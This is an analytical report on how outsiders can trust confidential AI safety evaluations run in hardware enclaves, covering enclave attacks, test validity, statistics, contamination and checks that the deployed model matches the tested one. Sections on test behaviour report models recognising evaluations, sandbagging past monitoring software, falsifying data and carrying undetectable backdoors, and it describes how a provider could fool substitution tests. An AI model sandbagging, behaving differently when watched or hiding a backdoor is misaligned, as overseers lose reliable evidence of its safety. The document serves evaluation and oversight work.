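Battering RAM, another physical attack, affected 3rd generation Intel Xeon processors and AMD's enclaves. AMD acknowledges in its notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that such attacks could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of what an enclave holds. An attacker might therefore not need to forge a report, because a genuine one could accompany a count that the attacker had altered in memory.

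The third result needs only software, not physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its signing keys. Milan is the first generation of AMD processors with the current kind of enclave. With the seed, an attacker can sign a report listing any firmware version, so requiring a recent version gives no protection on a chip whose seed has leaked. The seed is fixed at manufacture, so updating the firmware does not make it secret again.

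AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because its enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel likewise said that its products do not cover such attacks. AMD told Shen and Qin in April 2026 that it saw no need to act on the seed extraction, since the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only partly reassuring, because a well-made forgery would leave little evidence in the report itself.

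### When the run took place and who held the machine

A stolen key does the most damage when one signer holds the machine. Suppose A runs the evaluation on a server in its own building and has extracted the server's key. A can send B a forged report that contains the right measurement and B's own random number. B's checks pass, so B uploads its 500 requests, which A can read. A can return whatever score it likes, and B signs it in good faith. B's signature adds no protection, because the same forgery would have fooled the outsider. A later section discusses the case where the signers control the machine together and need to deceive only the outsider.

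The outsider should therefore ask who had physical access. Imamura recommends a neutral host with no incentive to attack either side, and suggests cloud companies because their data centres are closely guarded. AMD gives only enrolled cloud providers the signing keys that hide a chip's identity, so if the report is signed with one of these keys, it probably came from a cloud machine. If the report identifies the chip instead, the cloud company can confirm that it owned that chip on the day of the run. A signed statement from the host, published with the record, would be better evidence than either, though it is weaker if the host is part of A's corporate group or a large investor in A.

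Some flaws let an operator interfere with an enclave while it is running. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that such attacks have to be active, which limits the opportunity for them. If such a flaw becomes public in 2028, it casts doubt on a 2026 run only if somebody knew of it and used it at the time. A stolen signing key is worse because AMD's reports are undated, so the thief can create one today and claim it is two years old.

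If a public log or an outside timestamp shows that a record from a Milan chip existed before May 2026, when Shen and Qin published their method, that record is better evidence than one that appeared later. It isn't conclusive, because others may have found the method first. Outsiders can tell which records come from Milan chips, because AMD certifies each chip family separately and a Milan key will not pass as one from a newer family.

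When a manufacturer withdraws trust in a firmware version, Imamura proposes repeating the computation on updated hardware and issuing a new certificate. A and B can do this only if A has kept the exact weights and B has kept the requests secret, so they should plan for a rerun before either discards or publishes anything.

### Trusting manufacturers and cloud companies

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes an enclave as separating three roles: running the chip, securing it and controlling the data. With an AMD chip in a rented machine, the cloud company runs the chip, AMD secures it, and A and B control the data. With Nitro Enclaves, Amazon both runs and secures the chip. Jin and colleagues, who used Nitro, had to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and to protect the signing keys. Hugenroth and colleagues knew of no successful attack on Nitro,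 but thought this might be because researchers have less access to the hardware.

A manufacturer could produce a false report without breaking its own chip. As Gloria Z explains, whoever controls the keys that certify chips could certify a new key and sign any measurement with it, even without a chip. AMD also keeps the seeds for the signing keys it provides to cloud companies. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all headquartered in the United States. If A is American and B is Chinese, a third state could reasonably wonder whether Washington might order one of these companies to help. Gloria Z treats such collusion as a possibility that a treaty would have to allow for, not as something known to have happened, and considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on manufacturers from one country.

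How much this should worry the outsider depends on the result. Pressure from A's government would most plausibly be aimed at making A's model look safe, so the outsider has much more reason to doubt a 2.0% failure rate than a 40% one. If the manufacturer were in B's country, the outsider would have more reason to doubt a bad result for A.

Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders inspect part of the hardware, but they don't show how a factory made a particular chip or who kept a copy of its key.

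### Repeating the run on a second manufacturer's hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues suggest depending less on any one manufacturer by running the same reproducible build in several enclaves, each on a different company's hardware. If all the enclaves produce the same file, the user can rely on it as long as at least one of the companies is trustworthy, even without knowing which one.

A and B could run their evaluation on both AMD and Intel hardware, but the results would be harder to compare than two builds, which can be checked for an exact match. Two runs of a model can differ by a few failures even if nobody tampers with them. A second run with 12 failures would support the first, and one with 40 would show that something had gone wrong. But a second run would probably not reveal that somebody had changed 14 failures to 10.

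The two runs may also share weaknesses. They would use the same marking code, and both might depend on NVIDIA's GPUs. TEE.fail affected both AMD's and Intel's enclaves, so switching from one to the other gives little protection if A holds both machines. AMD and Intel are also both subject to American law.

Using enclaves from two manufacturers makes the score harder to forge, because a forger has to defeat both. But it also puts the signers' secrets at greater risk, because a leak from either enclave is enough to expose A's weights or B's requests. Hugenroth and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their basic design assumes that the source code isn't secret. A and B do have secrets to protect, so either might reasonably refuse to use two enclaves.

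For most published scores, a neutral host is the better first step because it makes the physical attacks much harder and doesn't require either company to upload its secrets twice. Repeating the run on a second manufacturer's hardware is worth the extra exposure when a government will base a licence or treaty obligation on the result. The second run should take place on a different host's premises, preferably with hardware from a company in another country if a suitable one exists.

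## Judging what the test suite can show

If the hardware and the code pass every check, the outsider knows that A's model failed 10 of the 500 items in a file with a particular hash. The hash identifies the file B used, but the file's title and purpose come only from B's description, which A signed without seeing the contents.

B might have uploaded either of two files. For the first, B hired chemists and biologists to write dangerous requests that look like ordinary laboratory work, so the danger is hard for a model to detect. The second consists of crude demands for help with mass murder. If A's model failed 10 items in either file, the two records would look alike and all the signatures would verify. That 2.0% failure rate might be an excellent result on the first file, but it would be alarming on the second, because A's model would have helped with 10 requests that nearly every commercial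 model refuses.

A file of harmless questions would be worse than either. If B's marking code checks the answers for dangerous content, every model, however unsafe, will get a low failure rate on it.

### Whether the suite measures what its title says

Researchers call this property construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers cannot observe a trait such as personality directly and have to infer it from answers to questions.

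Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In B's test suite, the task is to answer 500 requests, the metric is the percentage of failures, and the phenomenon is how A's model behaves when people ask it for dangerous help. A reader who concludes that A's model is safe relies on the task and metric to represent that behavior. The conclusion fails if the requests cover only toxins and the reader cares about cyberattacks, or if the requests are all in English and many of A's users write in Hindi.

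To find out how well published benchmarks handle this, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts read those 522, kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models, and answered the same set of questions about each.

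| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Uses random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly every article had at least one weakness, and 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Bean and colleagues give "harmlessness" as an example of a quality that people define differently, and B's suite is meant to measure something very similar.

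These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out private suites like B's, which may be better or worse than the published ones. But only about half of the published benchmarks offered evidence of validity, even though they had passed peer review, so an outsider has little reason to presume an unseen suite is valid just because a serious company wrote it.

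B can address much of this without revealing any requests. It can publish its definition of a hazardous request, the number of requests in each category and how it chose the requests. The evaluation code can also count failures by category. If B's suite has ten categories of 50 requests, the 10 failures might be spread evenly, or they might all concern nerve agents. In the second case, A's model failed 20% of the nerve agent requests and none in the other categories.

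### How AILuminate's makers limit their own claims

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes members from companies and universities. It tests whether a chatbot gives harmful answers, and testers used it in the 2026 pilot with a Google model, described in a later section. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains the design of version 1.0, which covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from one pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each set. Developers can practise on one set, a tenth of which is public. MLCommons uses the other set for grading and keeps it secret.

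MLCommons warns on its results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, that its tests "only have negative predictive power". They can provide evidence that a model is unsafe, but a good result means only that MLCommons has not found a critical weakness.

Ghosh and colleagues give several reasons for this caution. Each test is a single prompt and a single answer, so it misses harm that builds up over a long conversation. The prompts imitate naive users and users with a basic knowledge of how to mislead a chatbot, but not experts who adapt their attack to a particular model. They write that such an expert would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe answers. In a preliminary study for the project, the company PRISM Eval used software to revise prompts in response to a model's answers, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds.

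The marking rules further narrow what a pass means. AILuminate accepts medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if it includes a disclaimer, and markers do not check whether the advice is accurate. A model could recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine, tell the user to consult a doctor, and pass in that category. Readers can discover this rule because it is public, unlike a similar rule hidden in B's marking code.

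MLCommons will not say that a pass means safety, even though it has 12,000 secret prompts and public marking guidelines. A and B have even less basis for saying so, because they have only 500 prompts and nobody else has seen them.

### What 10 failures in 500 can show about the failure rate

Even a valid suite is a sample. B could have written thousands of other requests, and a different 500 would probably have produced a different number of failures. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. For small proportions, the Wilson interval works well:

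(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.02 and n = 500, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If B repeatedly drew 500 requests from the same large pool and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's failure rate on the whole pool.

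So the record cannot support fine comparisons. If a competing model failed 5 of the same 500 requests, its interval would run from about 0.4% to 2.3%, which overlaps with A's. The competitor may well be safer, but these two results do not establish it. Fewer requests would also make the interval wider. One failure in 50 is also 2.0%, but its interval runs from about 0.4% to 10.5%.

A perfect score would not show that the failure rate is zero. A model that fails 0.6% of requests has about a 5% chance of getting through 500 without a failure (0.994^500 ≈ 0.05). An outsider who sees no failures in 500 requests can rule out rates above about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. At a 0.6% failure rate, a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 harmful answers.

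These calculations assume the requests are independent. Suppose B instead wrote 50 basic requests and made ten versions of each by changing the name of the chemical. If A's model treats all ten versions alike, the 10 failures amount to one failure in 50, and the wider interval applies. AILuminate's suppliers could also write variants of a prompt, but MLCommons required them to submit the templates. B should at least say how many distinct requests it started from.

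The interval also leaves out marking errors, which Ghosh and colleagues believe to be the largest source of error in AILuminate. They set up its automatic markers to miss as few harmful answers as possible, so the markers wrongly flag many safe ones. When real failures are rare, a few false alarms change the score a lot. If A's model really failed 5 times and B's code also flagged 1% of the 495 safe answers, the record would show about 10 failures. A marking program that misses harmful answers, like the guardrail in the previous section, makes the count too low. If people re-marked a random sample of the answers inside an agreed confidential process, they could find out which kind of error is more common.

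### Why the interval covers only similar requests

A confidence interval applies to the pool from which B drew its requests. If B picked the requests by hand, that pool is hard to identify. Even if B drew them at random, the interval doesn't apply to requests outside the pool.

A small change to a test's instructions can change the result a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the safety testing of a model released in September 2026, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The model attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the institute changed them to rule out internet access more explicitly.

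The 95% intervals for these results are about 9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.4%, so chance cannot plausibly explain the difference. Someone who saw only the second result would have a precise estimate for one set of instructions and no warning about the other. B's 500 requests could mislead in the same way if they all use direct wording and real users ask indirectly.

### Earlier exposure to the tests

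A test is contaminated when a model has trained on its contents. Running B's suite in an enclave limits new leaks but does nothing about earlier ones. B may already have sent some of the same requests to A's ordinary online service, or copied them from a public benchmark. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from existing ones. A later section covers the case where B gives A the suite on purpose.

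In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by deliberately contaminating small language models (34 million to 344 million parameters). They trained the models on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Models trained with up to 10 copies scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

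The models had memorised solutions instead of learning mathematics, so their scores fell back to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. More randomness in the models' choice of words also removed most of the advantage from contamination, because one wrong word can throw off the rest of a memorised solution. At the highest levels of contamination, raising the randomness setting from 0 to 1 cut scores by a factor of up to 40.

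How far this applies to A's model is uncertain. Commercial models are much larger than the models tested, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, although further training on fresh text diluted the effect. Refusing a request also differs from solving a problem. Longer solutions were harder for the models to recite, and a memorised solution may run to hundreds of words, whereas a refusal can be one sentence. A model might therefore need less exposure to learn to refuse particular requests, but the experiment did not test this.

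Following the rewording test, B could write a second version of each request, with the same meaning in new words, and have the enclave run both sets. If A's model failed 10 of the originals and 60 of the rewritten ones, it had probably seen the originals. If it failed about 10 of each, it probably didn't pass the others by memorising their exact wording. B must write the second set for this evaluation and keep it offline until the run, or both sets may have leaked.

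AILuminate guards against overfitting with a reserve of unused prompts, which MLCommons can rotate into the secret set. But developers can request the whole practice set, which comes from the same pool as the secret set. A developer who trained on it might do well on the secret prompts without having memorised any of them. The score would then be accurate for prompts like AILuminate's but too favourable for other kinds.

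### Models that behave differently when tested

A suite can be valid, large and fresh and still miss a fault if the model acts differently during tests. For example, the model might deliberately underperform, which is often called sandbagging. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, such as designing a weapon, because a model that could do the task but gave wrong answers would get a low score and look harmless.

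OpenAI found that when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it did so without being caught, even by monitoring software designed to detect such deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. The tests don't show that the model sandbags without instructions, but the lack of observed cases is weak evidence that it doesn't when the detection method fails. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, quotes OpenAI's statement in the system card that the company would probably not catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly.

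Because B's suite tests refusals, a more important possibility is that a model may recognise the test and refuse requests it would grant to an ordinary user. The UK AI Security Institute uses the term "evaluation awareness" for cases where models both notice a test and change their behaviour because of it. These two claims need separate evidence, and there is much more evidence that models notice tests than that they change their behaviour as a result.

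OpenAI looked for test awareness by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its staff in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI removed every case where either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was still about 57%, so awareness that the models put into words does not seem to account for the reduction.

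Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested more often in scenarios designed to tempt it into deception. It did so in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-length setting and 50.6% at the highest. The model rarely misbehaved, falsifying data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task. But Apollo concluded that, with so much test awareness and only three days for testing, the low rates of misbehavior gave no substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI itself suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about how it will be graded much like contaminated tests.

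Counting such remarks detects awareness only when a model writes it down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could distinguish tests from real use when the UK AI Security Institute asked them directly. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in the institute's testing, the later Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. A transcript with no mention of a test is therefore poor evidence that the model did not recognise one.

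None of this shows that A's model refused B's requests because it noticed a test, but B's run would be easy to recognize as one. Each request arrives without any earlier conversation and asks for something blatantly dangerous, which real users rarely do. B could make its requests look more like real use by placing them in the middle of long, ordinary conversations. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it simulated a coding assistant inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. The evaluation code could also count how often A's model mentioned being tested and publish the number. A high count would be a good reason to distrust the 2.0%, though a low one would be only slightly reassuring.

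### Backdoors that testing cannot find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. A could train its model to refuse every hazardous request except those containing a certain string of characters. B's 500 requests would not reveal the backdoor unless at least one happened to include that string.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical search, however clever, can find a backdoor. The results concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The main example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company can give the bank an accurate model that also approves any applicant who knows how to alter a few insignificant digits of the application.

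The proof for testers who can only send inputs and see outputs uses digital signatures. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature made with the attacker's secret key, and changes its answer if so. A tester would in effect have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof works for any classifier and assumes that nobody can forge signatures in practice. A's and B's signatures on the record depend on the same assumption, so an outsider who rejects that assumption has no reason to trust the record.

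Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that even testers who have the complete model and its training data cannot efficiently distinguish a model with the backdoor from a clean one. The attacker changes only the random numbers used in training. But the proofs cover just two simple kinds of network, and large language models are neither kind. One uses a technique called random Fourier features, and its proof assumes that a certain noisy estimation problem, linked to hard lattice problems, has no efficient solution. The other has a single hidden layer with random weights, and its proof assumes that a faint pattern planted in random data is hard to find.

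The signature result is more relevant to B, which can only send requests to A's model through the enclave. An outsider can conclude from it that a clean score on B's requests, or on a much larger set, cannot rule out a backdoor, though it gives no reason to think that A has planted one. The result does not directly cover models that write text, although deciding whether to refuse a request is a kind of classification.

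Attackers install many backdoors by poisoning training examples, controlling only the labels that mark some inputs as triggers. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a trigger rule installed this way cannot be cryptographically hard to work out. If the training process can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack worked with a simple rule, and the defender recovered the rule. The models never learned a cryptographically hard rule, and attacks using one failed.

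This helps B very little. B has neither A's weights nor any examples of the trigger, and Kaneko's proof concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. A also trains its own model, so it is not limited to labels and could write a backdoor directly into the weights. Evidence against a backdoor would have to come from the training process. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways for a trainer to prove that it ran an agreed procedure with random numbers it did not choose, but they note that this takes much more computing than the training alone.

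### Expert review and partial disclosure

For faults that a good suite could detect, the outsider still needs to know whether B's suite is good. The simplest way to find out is for B to show the requests to experts who promise to keep them secret. The experts hash the file of requests with its salt, confirm that the hash matches the one in the record, and sign a statement of what they found. The statement should be specific, for instance that 430 of the 500 requests were for help that would be dangerous and hard to find elsewhere.

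The reviewers need the right expertise. MLCommons had 15 volunteers check 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, which can catch clumsy writing but can't show whether a chemical procedure would work. For its self-harm category, it brought in psychiatrists from Stanford because ordinary graders could miss dangerous answers. Experts also disagree, as Bean and colleagues' reviewers did, so at least two should judge each request separately and report how often they agreed. The outsider should also ask who chose and paid the reviewers.

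If B committed to each request separately, as an earlier section suggested, a regulator could instead pick 20 at random and ask B to open them. If half of the suite's 500 requests were mild, the chance of finding none among the 20 would be less than one in a million. If only 68 were mild, the chance of finding none would be about 5%. If the regulator opened 60 requests, the chance would be about 5% with only 22 mild requests in the suite.

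The regulator must choose the sample after B has committed, and neither company should be able to predict the choice. B should also retire the requests it opens, or show them only to the regulator. A sample can establish that the requests are hazardous and varied, but it is weak evidence about what B left out. To judge that, the outsider also needs B's list of categories.

If B opens its commitment to the whole suite later, outsiders can also reword the requests and try them on A's current model. But a regulator may have to decide on a licence years before B retires the suite, and some requests may contain information too dangerous to publish at all. Before the run, B should therefore say when it will publish the suite and what it will withhold, because a company that decides afterwards can keep an embarrassing suite secret indefinitely.

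### Control runs with other models

B can show what its suite detects, without revealing any of the tests, by running it on control models whose weaknesses people already know. The enclave runs the same suite and marking code on each model. If the control models are public, anyone can download them, compute their hashes and confirm which models B used.

One control should be a model that complies with almost anything, such as an open model with its refusal training removed. If it also gets a 2.0% failure rate, the suite or the marking code is useless. But this control is not enough on its own, as the invented figures below show for the three files at the start of this section.

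| Suite of 500 items | Failures: model without refusal training | Failures: older model with some refusal training | Failures: A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised laboratory requests | 460 | 150 | 10 |
| Crude demands | 480 | 12 | 10 |
| Harmless questions | 11 | 9 | 10 |

The model without refusal training reveals the harmless questions, on which the few failures are false alarms by the marking code. It complies with both the disguised requests and the crude ones, so distinguishing those takes the older model, which fails 15 times as often as A's model on the disguised requests but about as often on the crude ones. AILuminate bases most of its grades on a similar comparison, between each model's rate of harmful answers and that of a reference built from two of the safest small open models. A model is graded "Good" if its rate is between half and one and a half times the reference rate.

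B should test the marking code separately by giving it answers whose correct marks are already known. Schaeffer and colleagues found a serious bug this way when a widely used marking program scored MATH's own model solutions at about 70% instead of 100%.

A control model can also have a deliberate hidden fault. A researcher could train an open model to refuse hazardous requests except when they contain a secret phrase, and B could run its suite on that model without knowing the phrase. The model would probably have a very low failure rate. Publishing that rate next to A's 2.0% would give readers unfamiliar with backdoors an example of an unsafe model that passes the test.

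## Checking that the tested model is the deployed model

Suppose that B's suite is a good one and that the weights in the enclave really do fail about 2% of such requests. A's customers never use that enclave. They use an app or an online interface that A runs on other machines. A regulator who wants to apply the 2.0% to that service has to establish three more things:

1. The service runs the weights that B tested.
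2. Those weights have the same instructions, tools, filters and sampling settings around them as they had in the test.
3. A has no other, more capable model that it kept out of the test.

The signed record supports none of these by itself. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), which proposes proving test scores cryptographically, points out that such a proof shows only that a model with that score exists. Likewise, the record from A and B shows only that a certain file of weights failed 10 requests, and A could have deleted the file the next morning. B's signature doesn't help, because B has never seen the machines that serve A's customers.

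### The Llama 4 Maverick case

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone can download. LMArena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two models, had already ranked a model under that name. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reports an LMArena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". In the same post, Meta offered Maverick for download, but that was a different version from the one with the score.

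In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the ranked version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable version to the ranking and updated its policies. According to The Decoder (2025), the ranked version's answers in those comparisons were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The downloadable version ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put the downloadable version in 32nd place.

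Meta had a defence, since LMArena had not specifically forbidden customised versions and the model's full name included the word "Experimental", as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes. A Meta spokesperson quoted by AINews called the model a chat-optimised version that the company had experimented with.

LMArena's complaint concerned the label, not the votes. If the vote had taken place in an enclave, the chip's signature would have verified, the score would have been correct, and the hash would have been that of the experimental version. The hash would have helped in one way. Anyone could have hashed the downloaded weights and asked Meta why the two differed. A's customers can't do this, because A's weights are secret. They can at least compare the name in the record with the name of the product, and ask A about any word such as "experimental" or "preview" that appears in only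 one of them. (How many versions a company may try in private before it submits one is a matter for the next section.)

### How compression and updates break the link

An honest company can unintentionally deploy weights that don't match the hash of the tested model. Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash just as swapping in a different model would.

In Schnabl and colleagues' system, a preparation step links the tested model to the deployed one. A uploads the full model to an enclave, which compresses it, hashes both versions and publishes an attestation report linking the two hashes. A developer can then deploy the full model and refer customers to the test of the compressed one, which Schnabl and colleagues regard as a valid approximation.

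Their figures give some idea of how close the approximation is. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the compressed model scored 51.4% in the enclave, and the uncompressed model scored 58.9% on an ordinary GPU. The 7.5-point gap can't all be attributed to compression, because several other things differed or varied between the runs.

- The marking code could not read some of the compressed model's answers as A, B, C or D, and counted them as wrong. Without them the score is 57.4%, which implies about 52 unreadable answers out of 500.
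- The two set-ups allowed the model different amounts of text at once. Schnabl and colleagues name this, along with the number of bits per weight, as the cause of the gap.
- The set-ups used different software to run the model.
- The model picks its words partly at random. Two runs of the same compressed model outside the enclave scored 52.6% and 48.6%.

A separate comparison, run outside the enclave, better isolates the effect of compression. With the same questions and settings, the model scored 56.2% at 4 bits per weight and 57.5% at 8 bits, counting only readable answers. The share of readable answers was almost identical. So going from 8 bits to 4 lowered the score by about one point. Schnabl and colleagues attribute a much larger gap, between their 58.9% and a published score of 66.7%, to prompting, since the published test showed the model five worked examples before each question.

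On the toxicity test, the compressed model failed 2.4% of the time and the full model 2.6%, or about 12 and 13 failures respectively. With so few failures, the test might well have missed a 50% increase in the failure rate from compression.

The preparation step therefore proves that the compressed file came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A could try to train a model that refuses dangerous requests when compressed and grants them at full precision. Testing the version that A serves is better. Enclaves with GPUs make that practical for many models, though Schnabl and colleagues expect that a model too large for one GPU will still need preparation. If A serves both versions, B should run its suite on both.

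Updates are harder to deal with. Suppose A retrains its model a little every month. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the preparation step could also cover this retraining, so that an outsider could follow a chain of hashes from the tested weights to the current ones. But a short period of retraining can remove a model's refusals almost entirely, and the hashes wouldn't show whether it had. The 2.0% result should therefore lapse at the first update unless B repeats the run. This rule is strict, and A will object that most updates are trivial. But under a looser rule, somebody would have to decide which updates are trivial, and the easiest way to find out is to run the 500 requests again.

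### Serving the model from an enclave

The most direct way to show that customers get the tested weights is to serve the model from an enclave too, as Schnabl and colleagues do in their design.

1. The serving enclave downloads the attestation reports from the audit and the preparation step out of a public log, and includes them in its own attestation report.
2. A uploads its encrypted weights. The enclave hashes them and shuts down if the hash does not match.
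3. The user's software checks the enclave's report and encrypts the user's prompt so that only this enclave can read it.
4. The enclave runs the model and returns the reply with a fresh attestation report, which ties together the hash of the weights, the prompt, the reply and the audit score.

A user who receives a dangerous answer then has signed evidence to show a regulator. The hash check also catches honest mistakes, such as loading last month's version. But if B tested the compressed model and A serves the full one, the full model still passes the check because of the preparation step, and every reply comes with the compressed model's score.

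Imamura describes a similar arrangement, in which an open-source server runs inside the enclave and hashes the secret weights as it loads them. A certificate from an earlier audit links that hash to a benchmark score.

*Cove* (2026) generalises these designs. Earlier systems each needed a custom protocol, whereas Cove lets developers and auditors assemble audits from reusable attested steps. The paper describes serving a model together with proof of its test results as one possible use. Its working demonstration runs a confidential benchmark on Intel hardware but does not serve a model to the public, so an outsider should not assume that A can buy such a service ready-made.

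The cost of this depends mostly on the hardware. The prototype of Schnabl and colleagues had no GPU, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on an ordinary GPU. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost of an ordinary processor with no enclave.) The overhead is much smaller on a GPU with enclave support. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one such GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, as on a busy service, protection reduced output by about 3% and delayed the first word of each answer by 16%. With one request at a time, it reduced output by 15%. A very large model spread over many GPUs might lose more.

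For A, the expense is probably a smaller burden than having to open its serving software to review and no longer being able to alter the model quietly. Cai and colleagues see the main obstacle as whether providers are willing to take part.

This method covers only the users whose software checks the attestation report. If A offers enclaves to banks and hospitals, that doesn't show people who use its free app whether they are getting the tested model. Users can't rely on a "verified model" badge on A's website instead of the check, since A controls the website. The regulator should ask what share of A's traffic goes through enclaves that load only the tested weights.

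### Instructions, tools and filters

Two services can run identical weights and still answer the same request differently. Most products add hidden instructions to each conversation, and many add filters, web search or the ability to run code.

The per-reply report of Schnabl and colleagues lists the weights, the prompt, the reply and the score, but has no separate entry for hidden instructions. An outsider can rely on these instructions only if they are part of the software the enclave measured. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* closes this gap by having the enclave sign the hidden instructions too. Bicakci describes a commercial Microsoft service that publishes a policy naming the approved versions of the model, its instructions and the software that runs it. Either arrangement lets an outsider compare what customers get with the settings field of the record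 from A and B.

The differences can make the 2.0% too high or too low. If B tested the bare model and A's app has a filter that would have blocked 6 of the 10 harmful answers, the app's failure rate on those requests is 0.8%. If the filter was running during the test but A's business customers can switch it off, the rate for those who do may be far above 2.0%. A model with web search can also complete an answer that would otherwise be vague and harmless. A hash can't cover the contents of the web, so a record can show at most which tools the model had.

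Business customers also write their own instructions for the model. Thousands of products may use the same weights, and B can't test them all. It would help if B ran the suite on the bare model, on A's app as most people use it, and on the most permissive settings that A allows any customer. If the failure rates were 2.0%, 0.8% and 9.0%, a regulator concerned with the worst use of the model would want the 9.0% figure.

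### Testing the public service for a substitute

If A doesn't serve the model from an enclave, outsiders can only send requests to the service and study the answers. Researchers have developed tests that do this because some resellers of AI model access save money by substituting a cheaper model.

Simple tests are poor at checking whether the deployed model is the tested one. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its own compressed version, and the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than chance. The same technique can tell unrelated models apart with about 98% accuracy. Asking a model for its name fails if the provider instructs it to give another. Comparing answers word for word fails too. Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model in 100 attempts,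 probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares two large samples of answers. When the provider used a compressed version of the model for only 20% of requests, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest provider. A provider can evade detection even more effectively by recognising well-known test questions and sending only those to the real model. They concluded that no method based on software alone was reliable against a determined provider.

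Later tests are considerably better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for honest providers running the same model with different settings. The tester sends 200 ordinary requests, then uses a local copy of the advertised model to calculate how unlikely each answer would be if that model had produced it. Different settings tend to make all the answers a little more or less likely, so the method first corrects for a shift in the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely. Too many suggest that another model produced some of the batch.

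Across 26 honest services, the method raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a substitute model wrote 10% of the answers, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one of those, with long answers, the method almost never detected the substitution, even when the old release wrote a quarter of the answers. Services that compressed the weights heavily also passed when the answers were short. One service openly adds its own instructions to the advertised model, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

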